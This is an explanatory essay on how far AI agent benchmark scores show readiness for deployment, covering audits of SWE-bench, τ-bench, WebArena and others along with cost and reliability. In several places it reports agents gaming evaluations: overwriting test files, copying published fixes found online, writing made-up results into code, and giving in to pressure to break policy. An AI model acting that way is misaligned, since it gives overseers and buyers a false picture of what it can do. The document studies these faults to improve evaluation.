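# Do AI agent benchmarks show readiness for real-world deployment?

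## What an agent benchmark score is meant to show

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and takes a series of actions, using tools, to complete a task such as booking a flight or fixing a bug in a program. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks, with an environment for the agent to act in and a method of scoring the results. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, buyers consult them when choosing a product, and forecasters use them to judge how fast the technology is improving. Researchers and companies disagree about how far to rely on the scores. Researchers at Princeton University argued in 2024 that benchmarking practices encouraged developers to build agents that score well without being useful, and later audits found faulty tasks and scoring errors in widely used benchmarks. The companies mostly answer that the scores are imperfect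 but informative.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) treats the difference between agents and chatbots as one of degree. A system is more of an agent when its environment is complex, it needs little supervision, and the language model, rather than a fixed program, determines what happens next.

An agent is a model plus a scaffold (some developers say "harness"), the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the scaffold and the model together. The product may also contain more than one model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this happen on roughly 8% of its tasks and counted the weaker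 model's answers in the score. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure.

A grader determines whether the agent did the task. It may be a set of software tests, a text match, a check on the state of the environment, or a second language model working from a rubric. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked. A sound grader checks the database for the reservation instead of relying on the agent's statement.

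SWE-bench, probably the best-known agent benchmark, shows how these parts fit together. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from GitHub, a website where programmers store code, report problems ("issues") and propose changes. They collected about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that altered the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

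OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces one of the benchmark's tasks, in which a user of the web framework Django complains that the login code queries the database even when there is no username. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It writes a patch, a file listing the lines to change, and passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests of existing behavior still do. The human fix for this issue makes one function exit early. Much of the work is finding the right place to make the change, because the projects average 438,000 lines of code and the human fixes average about 33.

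The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. It had no real scaffold: a search program picked the files, and the model wrote its patch from those. According to a table in R&D World (2026), Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified by June 2026. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that OpenAI had engineers screen in 2024.

### From a score to a working agent

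Suppose an agent passes 80% of such tasks, and a company is thinking of using it to repair payroll software. The company needs to know whether the agent is ready for deployment, meaning that it will do the intended work well, reliably, safely and cheaply enough under the supervision planned for it. Five inferences lie between the score and that conclusion:

1. The grader is right. Patches that passed do fix the bugs, and patches that failed do not.
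2. The tasks need the ability. An agent could not pass by recalling the published fix or by exploiting a loophole.
3. The ability carries over to other tasks, in this case to private payroll code.
4. Success repeats. An agent that fixed a bug once would fix it again.
5. The cost of running the agent and the harm from its failures are acceptable.

Audits of tasks and graders can do much to establish whether a benchmark is sound. It is harder to establish whether its scores carry over to other work, because that work lies outside the benchmark. Jimenez and colleagues chose popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and better tested, but a company's payroll code may be neither. Benchmark developers also do not always state how broadly they mean a score to apply. Kapoor and colleagues sorted 17 agent benchmarks by intended generality, from a single narrow kind of problem to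 any task in any domain, and often had to guess which level was intended.

Task length also matters. AI as Normal Technology's *New paper*, the Princeton group's summary for general readers, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that calls a language model dozens of times, with a 2% chance of error at each call. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, an agent that makes 50 calls finishes without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.98 to the power of 50). An agent can therefore do well on short tasks and poorly on long ones.

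A score of 80% could describe an agent that solves the same four-fifths of the tasks every time, or one that has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. A company could learn which tasks the first agent fails and stop assigning them to it, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

A pass rate also doesn't show how much an agent costs to run or how long it takes. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, but it cost $26.54 and took about 44 minutes per task. Nor does a pass rate show how serious the failures are. SWE-bench counts a patch that does nothing and a patch that breaks the program as the same failure, although the difference would matter to a payroll department.

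Benchmark scores can be too low as well as too high. Most benchmarks test agents working alone, whereas many companies would have a person review an agent's output. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple feedback raised GPT-4's score on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%, and they conclude that testing without people may understate how useful agents are.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes that the effects of an evaluation's weak links multiply. If an evaluation loses 30% of its valid signal through badly made tasks, 20% through unrealistic simulation and 25% through poor judging, then at most 42% remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and the percentages are invented for illustration. It is not obvious that "valid signal" can be multiplied at all. Even without the arithmetic, the more modest point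 holds that a perfect grader cannot make up for the wrong tasks.

### Choosing the use first

The use of a score determines which of these inferences a reader needs, so the reader has to choose the use before judging the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish model evaluation, which addresses the scientific question of which models or methods are better, from downstream evaluation, which helps people decide which system to buy or use for a particular job.

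Researchers and buyers need to treat cost differently. A researcher testing whether a new training method works has reason to leave prices out, because they fall over time and favor companies with large operations. A buyer wants to know the current price, and the substitutes that researchers use for cost can be misleading. For instance, the French developer Mistral promoted a model with a chart that used "active parameters", the part of the network used for each word, as a stand-in for cost. On that chart, its earlier Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about as much as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but one cloud provider was charging twice as much for Mixtral.

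Kapoor and colleagues' main example is NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels that run from 50,000 to over a million words. Two common systems for this task are a long-context model, which reads the whole book before answering, and a retrieval system, which gives the model only a few relevant passages for each question. They found the two about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much on NovelQA, but less than a twentieth as much when questions came one at a time, as they would from readers.

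NovelQA puts all the questions about a book to the model at once. If reading the novel costs *N*, answering one question by retrieval costs *r*, and there are *q* questions, then on the benchmark the long-context model costs roughly *N* and retrieval costs *qr*. When the questions come separately, the long-context model must read the book each time, so its cost rises to *qN* while retrieval still costs *qr*. The benchmark therefore shrinks retrieval's cost advantage by a factor of *q*, and the reported figures fit a *q* of about ten.

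NovelQA is a sound test of whether models can handle long texts, but it was never offered as a buying guide. A developer who used it to choose a design for a book-answering service would misjudge the costs by a factor of ten. Even the corrected figure will go out of date, as downstream evaluations do, and someone will have to redo the evaluation. For example, Artificial Analysis lists a 98% cache discount for Claude Fable 5.2, which applies to text the model has recently processed. That discount would probably close much of the cost gap for a reader who asks several questions in one sitting.

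### The measurement critique

Social scientists have long had to measure abstract things they cannot observe directly, such as ideology or social class, which they call constructs. Some researchers want AI testing to adopt the same standards social scientists use. The central standard is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses an example from American health care to show how a proxy can mislead. Some programs offer extra help to the patients with the greatest care needs, and many of the models that select patients use care costs as a proxy for needs. But patients with poor access to care have lower costs at the same level of illness. In one such model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. The model could have predicted costs perfectly and still picked the wrong patients.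 Likewise, a benchmark score may be an exact count of passed tests but a poor measure of engineering skill. The paper adds that validity is a matter of degree and must be supported by argument and evidence.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, turn this into a procedure for generative AI: define the concept explicitly, build the instrument from that definition, take the measurements, and question the validity of the whole process before using the results. For SWE-bench, the broad concept might be "skill at software engineering" and the explicit definition "resolves a reported issue in an unfamiliar project without breaking what already works". That definition leaves out design, code review and talking to users. Wallach and colleagues also insist that an instrument valid enough in one context needs to be examined again before it is used in another. The NovelQA lesson is a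 specific case of this.

Benchmark developers often skip these steps. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested concepts. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that a benchmark measures what it claims to measure.

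These figures are only a rough guide to agent benchmarks, because the review covers language-model benchmarks of all kinds up to 2024, and two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately. SWE-bench would do better than most on realism, since its issues and fixes came from working programmers. Still, about half of the benchmarks reviewed came with no evidence of validity, so readers have to find that evidence themselves.

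Wallach and colleagues consider the objection that current evaluations "kind of work" and everyone uses them. They reply that this is no longer enough once AI systems enter real-world use. Their reply applies more strongly to a company about to deploy an agent than to a laboratory comparing two versions of a model, which may need only a rough test.

### The developers' defense

The best argument for public scores is that when everyone attempts the same tasks under the same conditions, claims are easier to compare and harder to exaggerate. Even Kapoor and colleagues attribute the rapid progress of machine learning over the last half century to benchmarks that let people compete on equal terms.

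Scores also track progress. OpenAI called SWE-bench Verified "a strong signal of capability progress" after its release, in the same statement in which it gave the benchmark up, and noted that tracking such progress is part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. And benchmarks expose weak systems cheaply. No one needed a theory of measurement to see that a model resolving 2% of issues was not about to replace a programmer. (Very low scores can mislead too: Anthropic warns that a task no model ever passes is usually a broken task.)

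Anthropic's guide makes the fullest practical case for testing agents. It says a team can run an agent through thousands of test tasks without affecting real users, catch faults before release, and evaluate a new model in days, while competitors without tests need weeks. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives tests a similar role, "ensuring forward progress and guarding against regressions", once developers have used an agent on their own work. Much of this argument is about tests that a team writes for its own product, so it applies only partly to public leaderboards.

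The common rules are also looser than they appear. In R&D World's June 2026 table, the score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, comes from a run with OpenAI's own scaffold. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic averaged its own coding scores over five trials but copied competitors' figures from their publications. Outside testers such as the research group Epoch AI, which publishes a *SWE-bench Verified* page, run the models themselves. This is fairer, but Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, which makes its newer results harder to compare with its older ones.

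Later releases moved to newer tests. According to a summary by Tabbit, Anthropic's September 2026 figures for Claude Fable 5.1 covered Terminal-Bench 4.0 for coding, OSWorld 2.0 for operating a computer and GDPval-AA v2 for office work. On a scientific version of Terminal-Bench, Anthropic reported a standard error of about 3.5 to 4.5 points. Fable 5.1's lead of almost 28 points over Fable 5 is much larger than that error, but the 4.3-point gap between Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 is too small to rank them.

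Developers also use scores in safety decisions. They publish system cards, which describe a model and the tests it went through. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used pre-release tests to judge that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risks the company had already assessed. But scores are one input among several. In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

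None of these developers claims that a score alone shows readiness, and their marketing also cites practical work. OpenAI presented customers' own trials of GPT-6 Astra, including legal work at the software firm Harvey, alongside its benchmark claims. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with finished projects, including software migrations and three working electronic devices, before discussing evaluations. The defense of benchmarks covers their use in comparing models, following progress, screening out weak systems and informing a wider safety judgment.

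Readers seem to be the ones who draw the stronger inference. Caban writes that benchmark scores are used to justify deployment decisions and regulatory claims, and Kapoor and colleagues say product developers commonly consult benchmarks meant for model evaluation, though they give no count. Under Anthropic's stricter rule, its engineers do not take a score at face value until someone has examined the test in detail and read some of the transcripts, which record what the agent did step by step.

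## Checking whether the tasks and graders measure the ability

Few buyers have time to read transcripts for every benchmark they consult, but they can find out whether someone has examined the tasks and grader. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for examining them, called the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

The checklist begins with task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The examiner looks for shortcuts and impossible tasks, checking for instance whether the environment resets between tasks, whether the agent can access the answers and whether a known correct solution passes. The next part covers outcome validity, which means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. The checks depend on the type of grader. Text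 matching should reject an answer that lists every possibility, software tests should exercise all the relevant code, and a check on the final state should accept every correct end state. The last part covers reporting, because some flaws are impractical to remove. Developers should disclose known flaws, estimate their effect on scores, and publish baselines and statistical uncertainty.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had faults in reporting. Even a small lapse counted as a fault, so MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, is among the seven with faults in task validity although it met 90% of the task checks. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, met none of the outcome checks. Both scores are from the project's website.

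The counts show that faults are common but don't measure how much they distort scores, so the researchers also ran experiments. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. KernelBench's tests varied the numbers fed to a program but not the shape or memory layout of the data, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

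### An airline test that an idle agent could pass

τ-bench, from the customer-service software company Sierra, uses a language model to play the customer. The agent follows a written policy as it talks to this customer and looks up or changes records in a database. The grader mainly checks whether the final database matches the expected one.

In 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50), the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. But an agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes these tasks. Zhu and colleagues built such an agent, and it scored 38%, above the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o.

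Repeating the test would not expose the problem, because an idle agent gets the same result every time. A score of 35% doesn't show that an agent can do any of the possible tasks, since the impossible ones alone could account for it. A high score is more informative. An agent that scores 80% has passed 40 tasks, of which at most 19 can be impossible, so it must have passed at least 21 of the other 31.

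The benchmark also had errors that lowered scores. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, found that wrong answer keys capped airline scores at roughly 70%. One key required the agent to send a delayed passenger a $150 certificate, although the policy allows this only after the passenger changes or cancels the booking, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. The study also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions lacked necessary detail. When Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks, GPT-5's average airline score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%. On the original tasks, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, roughly 32 points below the maximum for an agent that did everything right.

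Sierra has since corrected expected actions, removed ambiguities and tightened the grading in the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Many of these fixes, included in its March 2026 release, *𝜏³-Bench*, came from Amazon's audit and some from Anthropic. The code repository of Zhu's group, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, also includes a patch for the idle-agent loophole. Princeton researchers go further by keeping only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks in their main results, according to their *Benchmark* page for those tasks. Sierra reports that leading models now routinely score above 80% in the three repaired domains. Running an idle agent on the current version and reporting its score beside the others would be easy, and a buyer could reasonably ask for it.

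### Web agents: errors in both directions

WebArena contains working copies of six websites, including a Reddit clone and an online shop, and 812 tasks to do on them. In 2024 the leading agent, STeP, scored 35.8%, over ten points ahead of the next. Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP's developers had written fixed routines for the benchmark's own tasks. To open a user's profile on the Reddit clone, for example, STeP added "/user/" and the name to the web address. That routine would break if the site changed its addresses, and it would not help on a different site. STeP's developers had set out to build routines for known tasks, so this was not cheating. But a buyer who took 35.8% as a measure of general skill on the web would have been misled.

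The usual protection is a set of held-out tasks, which benchmark developers keep from the people building agents. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general the claimed ability is, the more these tasks should differ from the public ones. A test of flight booking needs websites with changed layouts, while a test of general web use needs unfamiliar kinds of tasks. Of the 17 benchmarks they surveyed, only 5 had suitable held-out tasks or plans for them, including just 1 of the 8 that covered a whole domain. Test tasks also leak by accident. In December 2025, Princeton removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's scaffold contained examples from the test.

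WebArena's graders made mistakes too. Zhu and colleagues estimated that lenient grading inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, they describe an agent that had to say how long a route would take. It answered "45 + 8 minutes" and passed, although the right answer was 63 minutes.

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error, in which the automatic grader failed runs that had succeeded. GPT-5.5 attempted a 165-task version of the benchmark in four setups, and reviewers rechecked the runs that the grader had failed. In each setup, the grader had rejected between 9 and 14 real successes, often because a correct answer was in the wrong format. These errors lowered the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. In the worst case, the grader accepted 43 tasks and the reviewers accepted 57. The reviewers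 checked only failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores, and some false passes may remain.

WebArena Verified, a repaired version of WebArena, has audited tasks and answers and more predictable graders (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026). *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) used the revised tasks in November 2026 but still had to drop some with unusable instructions or answers.

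Some tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, send agents to real websites, which change over time. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section no longer worked. In one, the grader looked for a page element called "search-date" that the site had since removed, so it failed agents that had done the task correctly. The researchers calculated that the broken tasks understated one agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, that figure is right only if the agent would have passed every broken task.

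The checklist recommends freezing the environment for this reason. But frozen copies of a few websites cannot show how an agent handles the rest of the web, and some researchers prefer to test on live sites even though the tasks then need upkeep. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from an older benchmark and found 47% invalid or out of date. They then assembled Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and promised to replace tasks as they expire.

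When Xue and colleagues tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, an earlier live-website benchmark. Human graders found that four of the agents each succeeded on about 30% of the new tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded on 56% and OpenAI's Operator on 61%. Part of the drop came from harder tasks. A simple agent that ran a Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a WebVoyager sample, but only 22% of an Online-Mind2Web sample. WebVoyager's grader also tended to mark tasks as successful when agents wrongly reported success.

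Agents have improved a great deal since then. In Princeton's runs for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best result on Online-Mind2Web was 42.3%. Steel's 2026 compilation, *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, lists GPT-5.4 at 93.0% and a Browser Use product at 97.0%. These figures are hard to compare with the 61% from 2025 because, as Steel warns, scores on this benchmark can depend heavily on whether people or a model did the grading. Xue and colleagues' model judge matched human judgments about 85% of the time, and one version of it overrated Operator by more than ten points. Scores from a judge with errors that large could show that agents have improved, but not whether an agent scoring 97% is better than one scoring 93%.

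### OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks

In February 2026, OpenAI reported material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it had audited. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, which were the most likely to be faulty.

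The most common fault was an overly strict test, found in 35.5% of the problems examined. One task was to make the programming tool Pylint read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the task, so a working fix that uses another name fails. Another 18.8% tested for requirements the task didn't state. For example, a change to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three problems, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

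OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems or answers were in models' training data. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task anyway, and its written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's later history. To check more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each could reproduce the published fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. This establishes that some of the answers were in the models' training data, but not how much this raised their scores.

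Claude Fable 5 later scored 95.0%, or 475 of the 500 problems. Even if it passed all 418 problems outside the flawed set, it must also have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Either the model had learned or guessed details that the issues left out, or OpenAI's reviewers flagged some problems that were fair.

OpenAI's reviewers may have been too harsh. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an Epoch AI report from June 2025, put the benchmark's error rate at only 5% to 10%. Brand and Denain looked at 40 of the 85 problems that none of the top five agents had solved and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark, and extending it to problems that only one or two agents had solved gives 10%. If OpenAI's reviewers had rejected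 problems at the same 35% rate, they would have found about 48 flawed ones, just under 10% of the benchmark. So most of the gap between the two estimates comes from how the reviewers judged the problems, not from how many they looked at. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each problem, which favors its figure, but both figures depend on the reviewers' judgment.

Both audits also concentrated on problems that models tended to fail. This works well for finding tests that are too strict but poorly for finding ones that are too lenient, because lenient tests let incorrect solutions pass. Zhu and colleagues cite a separate study that added tests to SWE-bench Verified and found that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks without a correct fix.

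When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew the recommendation.

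An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Five engineers reviewed each task separately from the agents and judged 249 broken. Besides strict tests and missing requirements, they found misleading instructions and tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Some of these faults raise scores and others lower them, so no one can correct a published score by adding or subtracting 30%.

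### Successes that agents looked up

SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from the history of real projects, so the correct fix is often on the public web. Even a perfect grader would pass an agent that found and copied the fix, because the fix is correct, so evaluators have to read the transcript to see where it came from.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a mid-2026 post by Jain from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes an audit of 731 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. A second AI agent read each transcript without knowing whether the attempt had passed. It judged that Opus had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful attempts. Opus had usually found the accepted change or the corrected file online, and less often had searched the project's stored history for the later change that fixed the bug.

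Cursor then removed the history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell by about 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the model had retrieved the answers for 63% of its original successes, those successes accounted for about 55 points of its original score. It could therefore apparently solve about three-quarters of those problems without looking up the answers. This estimate is rough because results vary between runs and the block also cut off ordinary documentation.

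Cursor has a commercial interest here because it sells Composer 2.5, which competes with Opus, and promotes its own private benchmark. But it reported that Composer's score fell further than Opus's, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, and GPT models generally showed smaller gaps than the newest Claude models.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, has independently confirmed the behavior, though not the 63% figure. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes agents that searched the project history or the web for existing fixes, and CAIS published their transcripts. When CAIS then hid the history and blocked GitHub, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, slightly above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. The two tests used different scaffolds, but the result fits Cursor's finding that this older model gained little from looking up existing fixes.

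A working programmer would be right to check whether someone had already fixed a bug, and Jain accepts that some tests should allow this. But the company with private payroll software has no published fix to find, so the 73.0% figure is the better guide to what it would get.

### What repair can and cannot fix

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that people found all of these flaws and have repaired many of them. Some developers now make repairs routinely. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks, dropped those that the latest models always solve, and adopted version numbers that show when users must rerun their agents. AI is also making audits easier. OpenAI says its models can now find faults that were once impractical to look for at scale. They still miss some, especially lenient tests. Engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, compared with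 4.1% in the review that relied on AI agents.

Repairing benchmarks is a good reply to the charge that they are hopelessly unreliable, but it helps buyers less with old scores, because repairs don't correct those unless someone reruns the agent. Repairs also can't remove published answers from models that have already learned them. OpenAI's solution is to have experts write new tasks in private. That reduces contamination, but it would make it harder for outsiders to do the kind of audit that exposed problems in τ-bench and WebArena.

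Fixing a benchmark can also make it less like real work. Brand and Denain point out that SWE-bench Verified selects clearly written issues with definite solutions, which leaves out much of the mess that engineers deal with. Clarifying instructions can have the same effect. In some of τ-bench's original tasks, the customer asked to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, and the grader accepted only one. Cuadron and colleagues added the missing details, which made the grading fair. But real customers will still leave out such details, and a good agent would ask which card they meant.

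## Checking cost and reliability over repeated runs

Even when the tasks are fair and the grader is accurate, a developer can raise a benchmark score by paying for more attempts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second try may succeed where the first failed. Retrying helps most when the agent can check its answers. For example, programming contests supply example tests, and an agent can keep writing programs until one passes them. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a DeepMind system whose accuracy on contest problems rose from almost 0% to over 15% with 1,000 tries and to over 30% with a million.

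They recommend plotting each agent's accuracy against its cost. A buyer can ignore any agent if another is both cheaper and more accurate. A line through the best remaining agents, called the Pareto frontier, shows the highest accuracy available at each price. The line runs straight between neighboring agents because a buyer could divide the work between them. If one agent completes 60% of tasks at $1 per task and another completes 80% at $3, sending half the tasks to each completes 70% at an average of $2. An agent that completes 65% at $2 is therefore a poor buy, even though neither of the other two is both cheaper and more accurate.

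In 2024 the group drew such a plot for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They reran three published agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, which test their own code, then debug it, explore alternatives or "reflect" on their mistakes. For comparison, they wrote much simpler agents. One called the same model up to five times, stopping when the code passed the example tests. Another did the same but made the model's output more random with each try. A third started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure.

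Over five runs, the agent that gradually added randomness was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than it did, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The models are now old and the problems easy, and the group said that planning and reflection might help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. But the comparison they introduced still applies, so a developer who credits a clever design for a high score needs to show that the design beats spending the same money on retries.

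The group also had trouble reproducing published results. Many reported accuracies were higher than the best of the group's own five runs. The developers of LATS and STeP had counted some wrong answers as right and left out a few tasks. Task order could also affect results. WebArena's Reddit clone limits how often an agent can post, so an agent that attempted all the posting tasks in a row was more likely to fail. Repeated runs would expose much of this variation, but they are expensive. At a limit of $4 per task, one run through the full SWE-bench could cost over $8,000.

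### Costs and logs on a shared leaderboard

The Princeton group built its own testing system to compare agents under the same conditions, and published the first results in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* in October 2025. The tests covered nine models and nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached the Pareto frontier on only one of the eight benchmarks it attempted. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting did not raise accuracy.

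Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard shows that agents with the same score can differ greatly in cost. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, OpenAI's o3 with a tool-using scaffold and its smaller o4-mini with a simpler scaffold both scored 9.2%, but the o3 run cost $111.11 and the o4-mini run cost $1.74. These prices date from 2025 because the Princeton group has paused adding new models while it works on reliability.

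The researchers also used an AI tool to search the agents' logs. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, agents on one benchmark found the published answers online in eight cases. Others wrote made-up results into their code to pass the tests. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should always examine logs. One example uses 13 τ-bench tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same overall score on the airline test, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. An airline choosing between them would want to know that, since real customers also push for refunds.

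Kirgis and colleagues answer the objection that only results matter by arguing that a shortcut may not work outside the benchmark. They also address the objection that the AI models reading the logs make mistakes too. They argue that spotting one specified behavior is easier than doing the task, and they recommend that people check a sample of the results. Human review works well for rare and serious acts, because a person can confirm every case the model flags. It is harder to know how many cases the model missed.

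### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent has probability *p* of completing a task and its attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks.

Suppose Agent A succeeds 60% of the time on every task. Agent B always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 20% of the time on the rest. Both have an average success rate of 60%, but eight attempts at each task separate them:

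| | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| Agent B | 60% | 92% | 50% |

Agent A is the better choice when someone can check the work and try again, as with code that has thorough tests. It will almost always succeed eventually, and if each agent stops at its first success, A needs about 1.7 attempts per task and B about 2.6. This advantage depends on the checker, because the agent will stop at a bad answer if the tests accept it.

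Agent B is the better choice for recurring unattended work, such as handling the same refund request from many customers. The company can assign half of the request types to Agent B and the rest to staff.

Faulty tasks distort pass^k because a single failure on one denies the agent credit for it. When Kirgis and colleagues removed 25 faulty tasks from the 50 in τ-bench's airline set, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents had almost never passed the faulty tasks five times in a row (about 1.6% of the time, calculated from these figures). The group had looked for faults partly among tasks that nearly every agent failed, so a large rise was likely. But Amazon's separate audit had already found many of the same faults.

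### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one part of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power judge their systems, and drew out four dimensions:

- **Consistency:** the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
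- **Robustness:** it still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the request differently.
- **Predictability:** its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded.
- **Safety:** it rarely breaks rules, and the harm is limited when it does.

The overall reliability score averages the first three. The researchers report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a good average.

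The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after Amazon's audit. Each agent did every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

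Their measure of consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A would score 0.04 and Agent B 0.68. (The February 2026 preprint used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results. The researchers have since corrected it, and their main conclusion held.) Because steady failure counts as consistent, the measure means little without the agent's accuracy. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an agent that completes only 16.7% of tasks scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while the agent with the best overall reliability scores 0.83.

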